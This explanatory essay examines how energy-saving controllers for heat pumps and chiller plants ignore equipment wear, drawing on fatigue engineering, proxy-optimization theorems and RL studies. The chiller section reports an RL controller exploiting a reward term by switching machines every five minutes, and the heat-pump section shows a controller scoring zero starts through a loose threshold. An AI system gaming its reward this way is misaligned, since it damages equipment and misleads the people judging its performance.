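# Equipment wear left out of the objectives of energy-saving and cost-saving controllers

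## What a control objective counts and what it leaves out

Automatic controllers run heat pumps, building chillers, grid batteries, wind turbines and power stations. A controller is a device or program that measures the state of a machine and adjusts it, as a household thermostat reads the room temperature and switches the heating on or off. Many newer controllers for energy equipment search through the possible ways of running the machine for the one that uses the least energy or costs the least money. Running a machine also uses up some of its life, which is called wear, and some ways of running it cause far more wear than others. Energy-saving and cost-saving controllers often take no account of this wear.

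A controller's objective is the quantity it minimizes or maximizes. A navigation app that looks for the quickest route has travel time as its objective. A constraint is a condition that every plan must meet. A driver who ticks "avoid toll roads" adds a constraint, and the app discards every toll route, even one that would save an hour. An objective is often a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. The owner of a heat pump wants affordable heating for as long as the equipment lasts, and this month's electricity bill is only a proxy for that.

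Two control methods come up repeatedly in work on energy equipment. Model predictive control (MPC) optimizes a plan over a short future window, carries out the first step, and then plans again with fresh measurements. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward, which takes the place of the objective.

Model predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL) can both easily leave out equipment wear. An MPC plan for the next day cannot include a bearing failure nine years away. An RL controller rewarded only for lowering the energy bill gets the same reward for two days with the same bill, even if the equipment wore more on one of them.

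Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller can run a machine tomorrow by plan A or plan B. Plan A saves $1.00 of energy and causes $0.20 of wear, so it is worth $0.80 to the owner. Plan B saves $1.05 but causes $0.60 of wear, so it is worth $0.45. A controller whose objective contains only energy selects plan B, which saves an extra $0.05 of electricity and causes an extra $0.40 of wear. The electricity saving shows on the meter the same day, while the wear shows up years later in a somewhat earlier repair bill that nobody can trace to one day's plan.

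The obvious remedy seems to be to add a wear cost to the objective, meaning an amount of money for each unit of wear, such as one compressor start. In this example the price can be quite inaccurate, because the controller chooses plan A at any charge between one eighth of the true cost of wear, where the two plans tie, and five times the true cost. Above five times, plan A also looks like a loss, so the controller leaves the machine as it was and forgoes the $0.80. The range is wide because the plans differ by forty cents in wear and only five in energy. Where the two differences are about equal, a small pricing error is enough to reverse the choice.

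### Fatigue and how engineers count it

Wear has to be measured before a control objective can include it. For metal parts, the main form of wear in these cases is fatigue, damage that builds up under repeated loading even when no single load would break the part. A paper clip, for example, survives one bend but snaps after several. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski (2014), in *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control*, trace the engineering treatment of fatigue back to August Wöhler, who in the 1860s suggested designing parts for a finite fatigue life.

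The basic measurement is simple. As *Probabilistic characterization of the effect of transient stochastic loads* (2020) describes it, a laboratory applies a regular back-and-forth load of known size to a specimen and counts the cycles until the specimen fails. Tests at several sizes of load give a curve of stress against cycles to failure, which engineers call the S-N curve or Wöhler curve. For many materials it is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

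s^k × N = K

Here s is the size of the stress cycle, N is the number of cycles to failure, and k and K are constants of the material. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski use k = 4 as an adequate value for steel structures. At that value, doubling the stress divides the life by sixteen, and 20 percent more stress cuts it roughly in half. Some metals, including steels, have a threshold stress below which they survive an unlimited number of cycles. The formula does not include this threshold.

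An S-N curve covers cycles of one size at a time. Miner's rule (also the Palmgren–Miner rule) extends it to a mixture by adding up the fraction of life that each cycle uses:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

where n is the number of cycles of a given size that the part has been through and N the number that would break it. The part fails, according to the rule, when D passes 1. Take 1,000 cycles of a size that fails after 10,000, together with 100,000 cycles of a size that fails after 1,000,000. Each group uses 0.1 of the life, so D is 0.2, and a part that went through this every year would last five years. One of the larger cycles does as much damage as a hundred of the smaller ones, yet with k = 4 it is only about 3.2 times the size.

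Real loads, such as those from gusts and waves, are usually too irregular to divide into obvious cycles, so someone must first decide what counts as a cycle. The usual method is rainflow counting, which Tatsuo Endo and M. Matsuishi developed in 1968. The name comes from an analogy with rain running down pagoda roofs. One version of the algorithm keeps only the turning points of the load record and examines them four at a time. If the middle two lie within the range of the outer two, they form a closed cycle. The algorithm records the cycle, deletes those two points and starts again.

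Suppose the stress in a steel part, in megapascals, passes through 0, 80, 30, 50, 10, 100 and 0. In the first four points, 0, 80, 30 and 50, the middle pair gives no cycle because 80 lies outside the span from 0 to 50. Moving along one point gives 80, 30, 50 and 10. Here 30 and 50 lie between 10 and 80, so they form a cycle with a range of 20. Removing them leaves 0, 80, 10, 100 and 0. Now 80 and 10 lie between 0 and 100, so they form a cycle with a range of 70. Removing them leaves 0, 100 and 0, which form a cycle with a range of 100.

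With k = 4, the largest of these cycles does about 81 percent of the damage, the 70-megapascal cycle 19 percent, and the smallest about a tenth of one percent. Naively counting each of the six swings as half a cycle of its own size gives a total about 13 percent lower, because it splits the long climb from 0 to 100 into smaller swings. Battery engineers apply the same cycle counting to a battery's level of charge.

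These tools are old but still in daily use. *FLOAT* (2026), on the design of towers for floating wind turbines, combines rainflow counting, S-N curves from an industry standard and Miner's rule. The tools also have well-known limits. Miner's rule and rainflow counting both ignore the order in which loads arrive, although Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski note that this order can contribute significantly to the damage. A Miner's sum of 1 also does not predict exactly when a part will break, because specimens of the same steel fail after different numbers of cycles. *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (2023) points out that an S-N curve therefore corresponds to a chosen probability of failure, which its users sometimes do not state.

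A more awkward problem for a controller is that it has to act before the stress cycle closes. In the example above, the 70-megapascal cycle closes only when the stress climbs back through 80 on its way to 100, so at the bottom of the dip nobody can yet tell which cycle the dip will belong to or how large that cycle will be. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski therefore class rainflow counting, and the equivalent loads that wind engineers derive from it, as tools for checking a controller after it has run. Designers who want a measure they can use inside the control loop often minimize a simpler measure of stress and hope that fatigue falls with it. Barradas Berglind and Wisniewski consider this an unreliable description of the damage.

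They also compare methods that could run inside the control loop. One estimates damage from the frequency content of the load. Another uses a hysteresis operator, a mathematical set of switches that flip when the load crosses set thresholds. An earlier proof shows that this operator can exactly reproduce the damage from a symmetric form of rainflow counting. In their trial, a rough version with three switches gave damage on the wrong scale, and they expected that they would still have to fit the switches to the material. So even where the physics is familiar, the quantity in the objective tends to be a proxy for wear.

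### A general result about omitted features

Leaving equipment life out of an objective is one instance of a wider problem, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several features of the world, and her utility rises with each. The features share a resource constraint, so increasing one leaves less for the others. Each feature also has a lower bound. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that includes only some of the features, and the machine raises that proxy as far as the constraint allows.

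Their first theorem holds that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lower bound. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum at the end. Lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to improve a feature in the objective. The proxy would then rise, so the process could not have ended. In terms of plans A and B, an energy objective favours more wear as long as it reduces energy use, however small the saving is relative to the added wear.

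That alone does not show harm, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state may not be suboptimal. A battery earns money only by cycling, and a good trading plan may well wear it out. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which harm is certain. The main condition is that, for any level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level form a closed and bounded set (compactness). Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. Diminishing returns on every feature, with a few technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. Under these conditions, for any level of utility, however low, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually reduces the person's utility to that level or below, provided the lower bound on an omitted feature is low enough.

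They illustrate this with a system that recommends content to users. Utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the system optimizes a proxy made up of revenue and engagement, utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls steeply. Every other pair of features also ends in a loss of utility.

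The proviso about lower bounds makes the theorem less useful as a guide to machines. The cost of a wrecked compressor, including its replacement and whatever the breakdown interrupts, may be large but is finite. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the same point more generally. His example has two features, x and y, neither of which can fall below zero, under the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone. Optimizing the proxy drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, for a utility of about 4.25. Someone who began at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, ends up worse off. Someone who began at x = y = 2, with a utility of 4, ends up better off, because the lower bound on y limited its loss to 2, which is less than the gain in x. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Neth also objects that the condition rules out any utility function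 with a limit to how bad things can get, and harm from proxies surely does not depend on there being no such limit.

Neth proposes a different test, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Given the first theorem, optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than when they started. This test fits equipment better. It holds for the owner of a working heat pump if no saving on electricity could pay for a ruined one, though it may not hold for the owner of a battery. Both versions describe only the long run, and Neth acknowledges that they don't establish how fast things go wrong. The exchange argument also applies only while more wear improves the objective, so it stops applying to an energy objective once further switching or cycling saves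 no more energy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies and a combination of them. The first is to forbid the machine to change the omitted features. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but the designer has to hold constant a long list of things she may not know about. The second is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the machine behaves as badly as the model permits, because the machine could give up a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in a counted one. The only safe move is then to switch it off at once. If the machine wastes nothing, the person can secure steady improvement by always including the features that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, provided she revises the objective faster than the machine changes the world. The combined remedy puts the most and the least valuable features into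 the objective at each step and holds everything else fixed. It leads to the best feasible state under further assumptions about the shape of the utility and cost functions.

Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out, because it requires measurements of every feature and of its effect on utility, and people use proxies because they lack exactly those measurements. This objection is weaker for equipment wear than for something like well-being. Engineers know that compressors and batteries wear out, and they can count starts and cycles, though it is hard to put a price on the wear. Neth more modestly suggests watching whether things are getting better or worse overall and stopping the optimization when they get worse. That rule fails when damage is slow, because the energy bill falls from the first day while the machine can keep working normally until late in its life.

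*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) later extended this result to objectives that include every feature a person cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, even the worst state in which no feature can improve without a loss in another is the optimum of some objective that counts every feature as good. In their example, the objective of a restaurant manager program counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet the program sacrifices satisfaction entirely. Adding wear to an objective therefore guarantees little unless its price is roughly right. The theorem shows only that such objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues make no claim about how often a designer would choose one.

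The strength of the optimizer matters as well as the quality of the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent does great harm with an imprecise objective, while one with sufficiently limited capabilities can still improve on the present with a suitable proxy. Something similar probably holds for machines. An optimizer that can switch a compressor every few minutes has many more ways to save pennies by shortening the compressor's life than a thermostat with a fixed switching band.

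### Putting wear back

Degradation-aware control includes wear in the controller's objective or constraints, and engineers build it in three main ways. They can add a cost term for wear to the objective, so that the controller weighs wear against energy at a stated price. They can set a hard limit on wear, or on the actions that cause it, that applies regardless of the potential savings. They can also add a slower decision layer that tracks wear over weeks or years and sets the prices or limits for the fast controller.

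## Heat pumps: charging a controller for each compressor start

The simplest way to account for wear in a heat pump controller's objective is to add a fixed charge for each compressor start. A heat pump moves heat from the outdoor air or the ground into a house by circulating a refrigerant, a fluid that evaporates where it picks up heat and condenses where it releases it. The compressor drives this circulation and is the most expensive part of the heat pump.

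### What a start does to the compressor

While the compressor is off, the pressures on its two sides even out and refrigerant vapour drifts through the circuit. Much of it ends up in the compressor, which, according to the manufacturer Danfoss, is then colder than the rest of the system. ACHR News, a trade paper for heating and cooling contractors, reports that the vapour condenses in the crankcase and thins the oil, so the bearings are poorly lubricated at the next start. If enough liquid has collected, some can enter the cylinders and cause further damage.

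Each start also pumps some of the compressor's oil into the pipes, and only the flow of refrigerant brings it back. According to a second article in ACHR News, if the compressor stops too soon, the oil stays in the pipes, the next start pumps out more, and a series of short runs can end in bearing failure. By this account, ten starts in quick succession do more harm than ten starts that are each followed by hours of running. Engineers call the first pattern short-cycling, which means switching a machine on and off at intervals too short for it to run as designed.

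Starts also waste energy, because the compressor has to rebuild the pressure difference before the heat pump reaches full output. In *Large-scale monitoring of residential heat pump cycling using smart meter data*, Brudermueller, Kreft and colleagues (2023) cite an example of a machine that took three minutes to reach 90 percent of its steady output, and a study that put the losses from short cycles at 5 to 30 percent. A controller that minimizes energy therefore has some reason to avoid short cycles even without a charge for each start, if its model includes these losses.

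A fixed-speed heat pump has to start often. If it delivers 12 kilowatts and the house needs 3, it must run for a quarter of the time, in a few long stretches or many short ones. A variable-speed unit can keep running by slowing down, but only to its minimum speed. Bampi, Avci and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the effect of storage operation in Single-Family Homes*, monitored seven German houses with variable-speed heat pumps through 2023. Each heat pump started roughly 1,700 to 3,750 times that year for space heating and hot water combined, although for the air-source units the count includes restarts after defrosting. Bampi and colleagues suspect that the heat pumps were too large for the houses or adjusted their speed badly. One house needed about 3.1 kilowatts in freezing weather and had a 12-kilowatt unit. Even at 20 percent of full speed, such a unit delivers about 2.4 kilowatts,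 so in milder weather it has to switch on and off like a fixed-speed one.

The mechanism by which starts wear a compressor is well understood, but there is much less evidence linking starts to actual failures. Brudermueller and colleagues followed 503 Swiss heat pumps over 21 months and found unusual cycling more than twice as often in air-source units as in ground-source ones. But they measured electricity use, and they cite an earlier publication for the claim that frequent cycling shortens a heat pump's life. EA Technology, which tested a heat pump in a British test house, says only that very rapid cycling is "likely" to cause extra compressor wear. It adds that most manufacturers prevent extreme cycling, typically with a limit of six starts an hour. The amount of damage a single start causes is not well understood.

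### A reward with a price on each start

Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) object that most reinforcement learning (RL) studies of building control use rewards based only on comfort and energy cost. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, they train two RL controllers with a penalty for each compressor start.

Their test house comes from BOPTEST, a collection of simulated buildings that lets researchers compare controllers on equal terms. Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*, describe it as a home for a family of five in Brussels, with floor heating and a 15-kilowatt variable-speed heat pump. Every 15 minutes the controller picks a compressor capacity between 0 (off) and 1 (full). Its reward is the negative of a sum:

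discomfort + electricity cost + compressor wear

Discomfort is the number of degrees outside the comfort range multiplied by the hours spent there, in kelvin-hours. Electricity cost is in euros. Each compressor start adds €0.0133 for wear, which is the €2,000 price of a replacement compressor divided by 150,000 starts. A start less than an hour after the previous one carries a surcharge. All three terms have a weight of 1, so one kelvin-hour of discomfort counts as much as one euro of electricity or 75 starts without the surcharge.

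Other researchers have used charges of a similar size. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with air compressors, charges as much for a start as for a minute of running at full power. At the electricity prices in the Brussels test, the €0.0133 charge would buy less than a minute at full power.

Ahmed and colleagues gave the same reward to two standard algorithms. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) adds a bonus for keeping actions varied during training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has no comparable bonus and adjusts its behaviour in small increments, using only fresh experience. They trained both for five million steps on a fast approximate model of the house, then tested them on BOPTEST itself over a January fortnight around the day of peak heating demand and a fortnight of typical demand in April and May.

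| Period | Controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Cost as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | Built-in | 1.07 | 8.38 | 0.909 |
| Peak | SAC | 0 | 0.78 | 1.013 |
| Peak | PPO | 4.29 | about 6.9 | 0.631 |
| Typical | Built-in | 1.50 | 9.45 | 0.413 |
| Typical | SAC | 0 | 6.32 | 0.631 |
| Typical | PPO | 2.64 | 9.09 | 0.255 |

The headline result comes from the peak period, when SAC cut discomfort by 90.7 percent and raised cost by 11.5 percent. The trade-off was much worse in the typical period, when discomfort fell by a third and cost rose by 53 percent.

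An earlier experiment suggests that the comfort did not have to cost extra. Blum and colleagues ran an MPC controller in the same house over the same January fortnight, with perfect forecasts and a simpler tariff, and reported reductions of up to 90.8 percent in discomfort and 27.2 percent in cost. The controller saved money by running the compressor at full load, which is more efficient and lets the fan and circulation pump turn off between runs. Blum and colleagues call this an idealization, because their simulation had no start-up losses and they imposed no minimum run time. The controller therefore incurred no penalty for switching the compressor off and on.

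BOPTEST does not score equipment cycling either, though Blum and colleagues mention that they might add a measure of it later. The project ran under the International Building Performance Simulation Association (IBPSA), whose *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* includes no such measure in its list of core scores.

### What counts as running

SAC's count of zero depends on a loose definition of when the compressor is on. Ahmed and colleagues counted it as on whenever the capacity command was above 0.001, which is about 15 watts of heat for a 15-kilowatt unit. SAC's command fell as low as 0.007 in the peak period and 0.001 in the typical one. Ahmed and colleagues concede that the threshold is permissive, and say that the lowest stable setting of a real variable-speed unit is 10 to 20 percent of capacity.

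SAC's reported command averaged 0.098 in the typical period, so a real compressor that cannot run below 0.10 would have to switch off at some point to deliver the same output. If its minimum were 0.20, it would be off for more than half the time. The number of starts would depend on how the controller grouped its running time, which we cannot determine from the experiment.

The comparison with the built-in controller is also uneven, because "on" for that controller meant a power draw above 50 watts. If power falls in proportion to the command, as Blum and colleagues assume in their control model, SAC's lowest setting in the peak period drew about 30 watts, so SAC probably also switched off by the 50-watt test.

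According to IBPSA, the built-in controller adjusts the compressor speed continuously rather than only switching it on and off like a thermostat. In both periods, its command changed less from step to step than SAC's did. SAC differed mainly in never sending a zero command. In the simulator, the fan and the floor-heating pump run whenever the command is above zero, so SAC kept both on for two weeks at a time. Ahmed and colleagues attribute SAC's higher bill to extra heat, but the fan and pump probably used some of the electricity.

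The number of starts is a proxy for wear, but a controller can keep it at zero by sending a near-zero command, which would not protect a real compressor. The reward also does not penalize running hours, so continuous running counts as causing no wear.

### Whether the charge changed anything

Ahmed and colleagues did not train either algorithm without the wear penalty, so their experiment cannot show its effect. PPO trained with the same penalty and still started the compressor about two to four times as often as the built-in controller. They attribute SAC's result to its bonus for varied actions, which favours intermediate settings over fully on or fully off. That bonus would work the same way without a penalty on starts. They also report only one result for each algorithm, with no spread over repeated training runs, although RL results often differ between runs. They leave varying the weight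 on wear to future work.

### Euros and euros per square metre

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the wear SAC avoids is worth more than its extra running cost. In the peak period, SAC avoided 15 starts, worth €0.20, and cost 0.104 more to run. In the typical period, it avoided 21 starts, worth €0.28, and cost 0.218 more. On these figures, the wear saving was about twice the extra cost in the peak period and 1.3 times the extra cost in the typical period.

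The two sides of this sum are in different units. BOPTEST divides the cost of energy by the building's floor area, as both the formula in Blum and colleagues and IBPSA's definition show. Energy is per square metre too, and *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings* (2026), which uses version 0.9.0 of the software, still reports it that way. Ahmed and colleagues label their columns only as euros and kilowatt-hours, but their energy figures confirm that the labels leave out "per square metre". If 3.478 kilowatt-hours were the total for the peak fortnight, a family home would have been heated in January on an average of ten watts, which is far too little.

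The floor plan in IBPSA's *Test Cases* is 12 by 16 metres, or 192 square metres. Multiplying by that area gives the cost for the whole house:

| Period | SAC's extra running cost | Wear avoided at €0.0133 per start | Price per start needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | €20 | €0.20 | €1.33 |
| Typical | €42 | €0.28 | €2.00 |

So the avoided wear offsets about one percent of the extra cost. At the break-even prices, a €2,000 compressor would last only 1,000 to 1,500 starts, and Bampi and colleagues counted more starts than that in a year for every heat pump they monitored. Apart from reducing wear, the extra spending improved comfort, at about €2.60 per kelvin-hour of discomfort avoided in the peak period and €13 in the typical period.

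Which algorithm did better also depends on the unit of the cost term. As printed, the reward counts electricity in euros for the whole house. Adding up the three terms from the BOPTEST results, without the surcharge, gives 183 for the built-in controller in the peak period, 195 for SAC and 129 for PPO, where lower is better. In the typical period the sums are 89, 127 and 59. On this reading PPO was the better optimizer, and its frequent starts were worthwhile, since compared with the built-in controller it saved €53 of electricity in the peak fortnight and was charged €0.60 for 45 extra starts. If the cost term is per square metre, SAC comes first in both periods. Both algorithms trained on the approximate model rather than on BOPTEST, so the rewards they received in training may have differed from these totals.

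PPO caused slightly less discomfort than the built-in controller in both periods, so its low cost can't be entirely the result of leaving the house cold, the reason Ahmed and colleagues give for dismissing it.

At €0.0133 per start, the built-in controller's starts cost one or two cents a day, while its electricity costs about €12.50 a day in the peak period and €5.70 in the typical one. A controller that minimizes the total will therefore add almost nothing to the electricity bill to avoid starts. If the figure of 150,000 starts is right, there is no reason to avoid them. At 1.5 starts a day, a compressor would take more than 270 years to reach that number, and the busiest of the German heat pumps would take about 40. Reaching it within three years would require about six starts an hour around the clock.

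Perhaps a few starts a day do not matter and something else ends the compressor's life first. But Ahmed and colleagues cite no source for the 150,000 figure, and a flat price charges the same for a start after a long, steady run as for the fifth start in an hour. If the trade accounts of oil loss are right, the fifth start does more damage. The surcharge on closely spaced starts is an improvement, but it would have to be far more than a cent or two to compete with electricity savings of several euros a day. Setting it properly would require records of both compressor failures and the spacing of starts, and the German and Swiss monitoring studies recorded how the machines ran but not how long their compressors lasted.

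## Chiller plants: a learned controller that switched machines every five minutes

If a plant has several compressors, a designer can also reward the controller for sharing the work evenly among them, so that none wears out early. In a 2022 simulation, a controller earned this reward by switching its machines on and off every five minutes.

The simulated equipment was a chiller plant, which makes cold water to cool a large building or a group of buildings. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes such a plant as two separate loops of water. One loop carries cold water through the building, where it picks up heat. Chillers move that heat to the second loop, which carries it to cooling towers outside, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Each chiller works like a large refrigerator, and its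 compressor does the same job as the one in a heat pump.

Plants usually have several chillers, to cope with the hottest days and to have a spare if one fails, so the controller has to decide how many to run. In records from a real plant, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found that one chiller used less power than two at a cooling load of about 700 kilowatts, while two used less than one at about 2,800. If the load hovers around the level where one chiller and two use the same power, a controller that counts only energy has an incentive to keep switching the second chiller on and off.

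Operators avoid switching chillers frequently because each start wears the compressor. They typically leave a chiller on or off for at least a few hours. They also slowly balance running time between machines, so that one does not wear out while another stands idle. At the plants Luo and colleagues worked on, running time had to balance over several weeks, and the chillers' starting order could change only every few weeks.

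### Paying a controller for even use

*A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (Wang, Willes and colleagues, 2023) used a reward with no term for wear, like many other studies in building control. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and DeepMind, 2022) included a term for using machines evenly. Its experiment ran on the simulator that Chervonyi and colleagues had built.

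Their plant had two chillers, and one was enough to meet the load. Every five minutes the controller chose which chillers to run and how cold each should make its water, between 38 and 46°F (3 to 8°C). An episode, meaning one complete run of the simulation, lasted 12 hours and so contained 144 decisions. Wong and colleagues wanted the controller to run one chiller at a time, change machines every few hours, and keep the temperature between 50 and 60°F. At each step it received this reward:

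30h^5 + 4p^2 − 2c^2, minus 25 unless exactly one chiller is running

The energy term uses p = 1/(1 + w/1000), where w is the plant's power draw, so p rises towards 1 as power falls. The temperature term uses c, the number of degrees outside the permitted band. Wong and colleagues got the best results by narrowing the band in the reward to 53–57°F, which left a margin inside the real limits.

The remaining quantity, h, measures how evenly the chillers have shared the running time since the episode began. It is the entropy of the two shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If a and b are the fractions of total running time on each chiller, then

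h = −(a log₂ a + b log₂ b)

This is 0 when only one chiller has ever run and 1 when both have run equally long. Raising it to the fifth power makes the reward fall away quickly as the split becomes uneven:

| Split of running time | h | Points per step (30h^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.81 | 10.5 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 25.9 |
| 50 / 50 | 1 | 30 |

A controller could also earn these points by running both chillers all the time, which splits the running time equally. Wong and colleagues added the 25-point deduction to prevent this.

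### How the balance term produced more switching

Wong and colleagues trained several RL algorithms on this reward. One of them, DMPO, learned to turn the chillers on and off every five minutes. Its final score was slightly higher than that of the controller they preferred, and they attribute the difference to the balance term. They describe this switching as infeasible in a real plant because rapid cycling damages chillers.

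The trouble comes from when the reward pays out. The count of running time starts from zero in every episode, and the controller collects the balance term at every step. A controller that runs one chiller for six hours and then the other for six has shared the work perfectly by the end, but it earns nothing from the balance term in the first half. A controller that changes machines every five minutes earns the full 30 points at its second step and stays close to 30 for most of the episode. With the published weights, and exactly one chiller running throughout, the balance term pays roughly this much over 12 hours:

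| Change of machine | Number of changes | Balance points |
|---|---|---|
| Every five minutes | 143 | 4,270 |
| Every four hours | 2 | 2,050 |
| Once, after six hours | 1 | 1,240 |

The energy term is worth at most 4 points a step, or 576 over the episode. Each start uses extra energy in the simulator, but avoiding that energy use could not make up for 2,200 lost balance points. DMPO cannot have alternated this regularly, because its actual lead was much smaller than the table implies. It probably ran both chillers or neither at many steps and lost 25 points each time.

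Wong and colleagues searched for weights that encouraged DMPO to switch chillers, then used the same weights for the other algorithms. Two of these, DDPG and D4PG, instead kept one chiller or both running for an entire episode.

Running time is a reasonable proxy for wear only if starts are rare. Two chillers that each run for six hours in five-minute bursts wear far more than two that each run for six hours without a break, although all four have the same running time. The term rewarded distributing wear evenly but did not account for total wear.

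An obvious fix is to penalize switching as well. Wong and colleagues tried many rewards, including some that penalized frequent switching, and report that the controllers struggled to learn any meaningful behaviour from them. They do not say how large the penalties were. One likely difficulty is that the penalty for a switch would apply at once, while the benefit of a well-timed switch comes later. After one chiller has run for four hours, the other has to run for 80 minutes before the balance term reaches 10 points a step.

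The penalty would also have to be very large. A controller could change machines after 5 minutes and then make each run twice as long as the last (10 minutes, 20, 40 and so on). It would change machines only seven times in the 12 hours, though four of those changes would fall in the first 75 minutes, and it would collect about 3,600 balance points. For the four-hour schedule to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed 300 points per change, which is over half of the most the energy term can add in the whole episode.

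Carrying the running time over from one day to the next, as operators do, would remove most of the incentive to switch chillers quickly. If each chiller already had 100 hours on its meter, running one for four more hours would lower the balance term by only 0.04 points a step. But the reward for switching would be just as small, so the controller would have to learn from weeks of operation instead of half a day.

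### A slow controller above a fast one

Wong and colleagues kept the reward and divided the controller into two levels, a method called hierarchical reinforcement learning. The upper level decides which chillers run. It can then hand over to the lower level for five minutes to four hours, during which the lower level only adjusts the water temperatures. The upper level's reward has the balance and energy terms and the 25-point deduction, and the lower level's has the energy and temperature terms.

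This controller ran one chiller at a time, each for a few hours. Over 20 test episodes, it used 10 percent less energy than DMPO and 17 percent less than a rule-based policy modelled on the ones used in real buildings.

Since no operator would accept DMPO's schedule, the 17 percent is the more useful figure, but the rule-based policy was a fairly weak baseline. It kept the chilled water at a fixed 41°F, while the two-level controller could adjust the temperature, so part of the saving probably had nothing to do with when the chillers switched. The rule-based policy also added a chiller after only ten minutes above the upper temperature limit and dropped one after fifteen minutes below the lower limit.

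The two-level design did not correct the reward either. The upper level could still change chillers at every step, and could have earned more balance points by doing so. In the episode that Wong and colleagues show, it first changed chillers after four hours, the longest period for which it could hand over control. That limit may explain the long runs as much as anything the controller learned about wear. A stronger learning algorithm in the same design might switch as often as DMPO did.

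Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the controller in a real building. They also had no direct measure of wear and judged the controllers partly by how long each chiller stayed off before its next start.

### Minimum run times and smoothness penalties

A much simpler remedy is a minimum on and off time, which keeps a chiller in its new state for a fixed period after each change. With a two-hour minimum, a chiller could change state only about six times in a 12-hour episode, however much the reward favoured switching. The designer has to choose the duration but does not need to know what a start costs.

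A minimum run time commits the controller to each decision for longer. Luo and colleagues point out that, before turning a chiller off under a two-hour rule, the controller must predict whether the remaining machines can provide enough cooling for the next two hours. Wong and colleagues also tested a two-level controller whose upper level could act only once an hour, which works much like a minimum run time. It switched less rapidly than DMPO, but at times it turned off both chillers to save energy and let the temperature go out of range. A two-hour minimum run time also doesn't discourage the controller from starting a chiller every two hours when every four would be enough.

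Smoothness penalties discourage abrupt changes in a controller's commands. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, replace the usual training goal J with

J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

Here L_T is the difference between the commands at one step and the next, and L_S is the difference between the commands for two nearly identical situations. The two λs set the strength of each penalty. These penalties act directly on the neural network that chooses the commands, whereas a term in the reward acts through a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong. This might partly explain why penalties on switching in the reward worked so badly for Wong and colleagues, though they did not test this.

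On a real quadrotor drone, the method cut the average current to 4.9 amps, from 22.9 with the best earlier neural-network controller. The average error in following the pilot's commands rose from 5.2 to 9.3 degrees per second, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. They also say that motor wear fell, although they measured current and smoothness rather than motor life.

This approach suits water temperatures and pump speeds better than on/off switches. Suppose a network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the chiller runs whenever the number is above 0.5. A drift from 0.49 to 0.51 and back is almost perfectly smooth, but it starts and stops the compressor. Researchers are still revising these penalties. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) compares several versions on simulated tasks such as balancing a double pendulum.

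Mysore and colleagues also tried filtering the output of an already trained controller. In a simple tracking task, one filter caused a complete loss of control, because the network had trained without it and overcompensated for the unfamiliar response. A minimum run time added after training could cause similar trouble. Training the controller with the limit in place, and including among its inputs how long each chiller must wait before it can switch again, would be safer.

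### What live plants do

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, tested an RL controller on working chiller plants at a university and at a commercial complex with shops, restaurants and apartments. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Constraints protected the machines, for example by preventing a chiller from turning on and off more than once every two hours.

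They also divided the decisions into two levels. At the upper level, hand-written rules based on engineering knowledge and past data chose the number of chillers. At the lower level, the learned controller chose the remaining settings with a 15-minute horizon. They excluded the order of the chillers from the controller's decisions because that order changed over weeks. Several of the same researchers worked on the simulation by Wong and colleagues, who cite experience with real plants as their motivation. The learned upper level in that simulation would do the job of the hand-written rules.

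The live controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other than Trane's own rules, which engineers had tuned beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this as evidence for RL in commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

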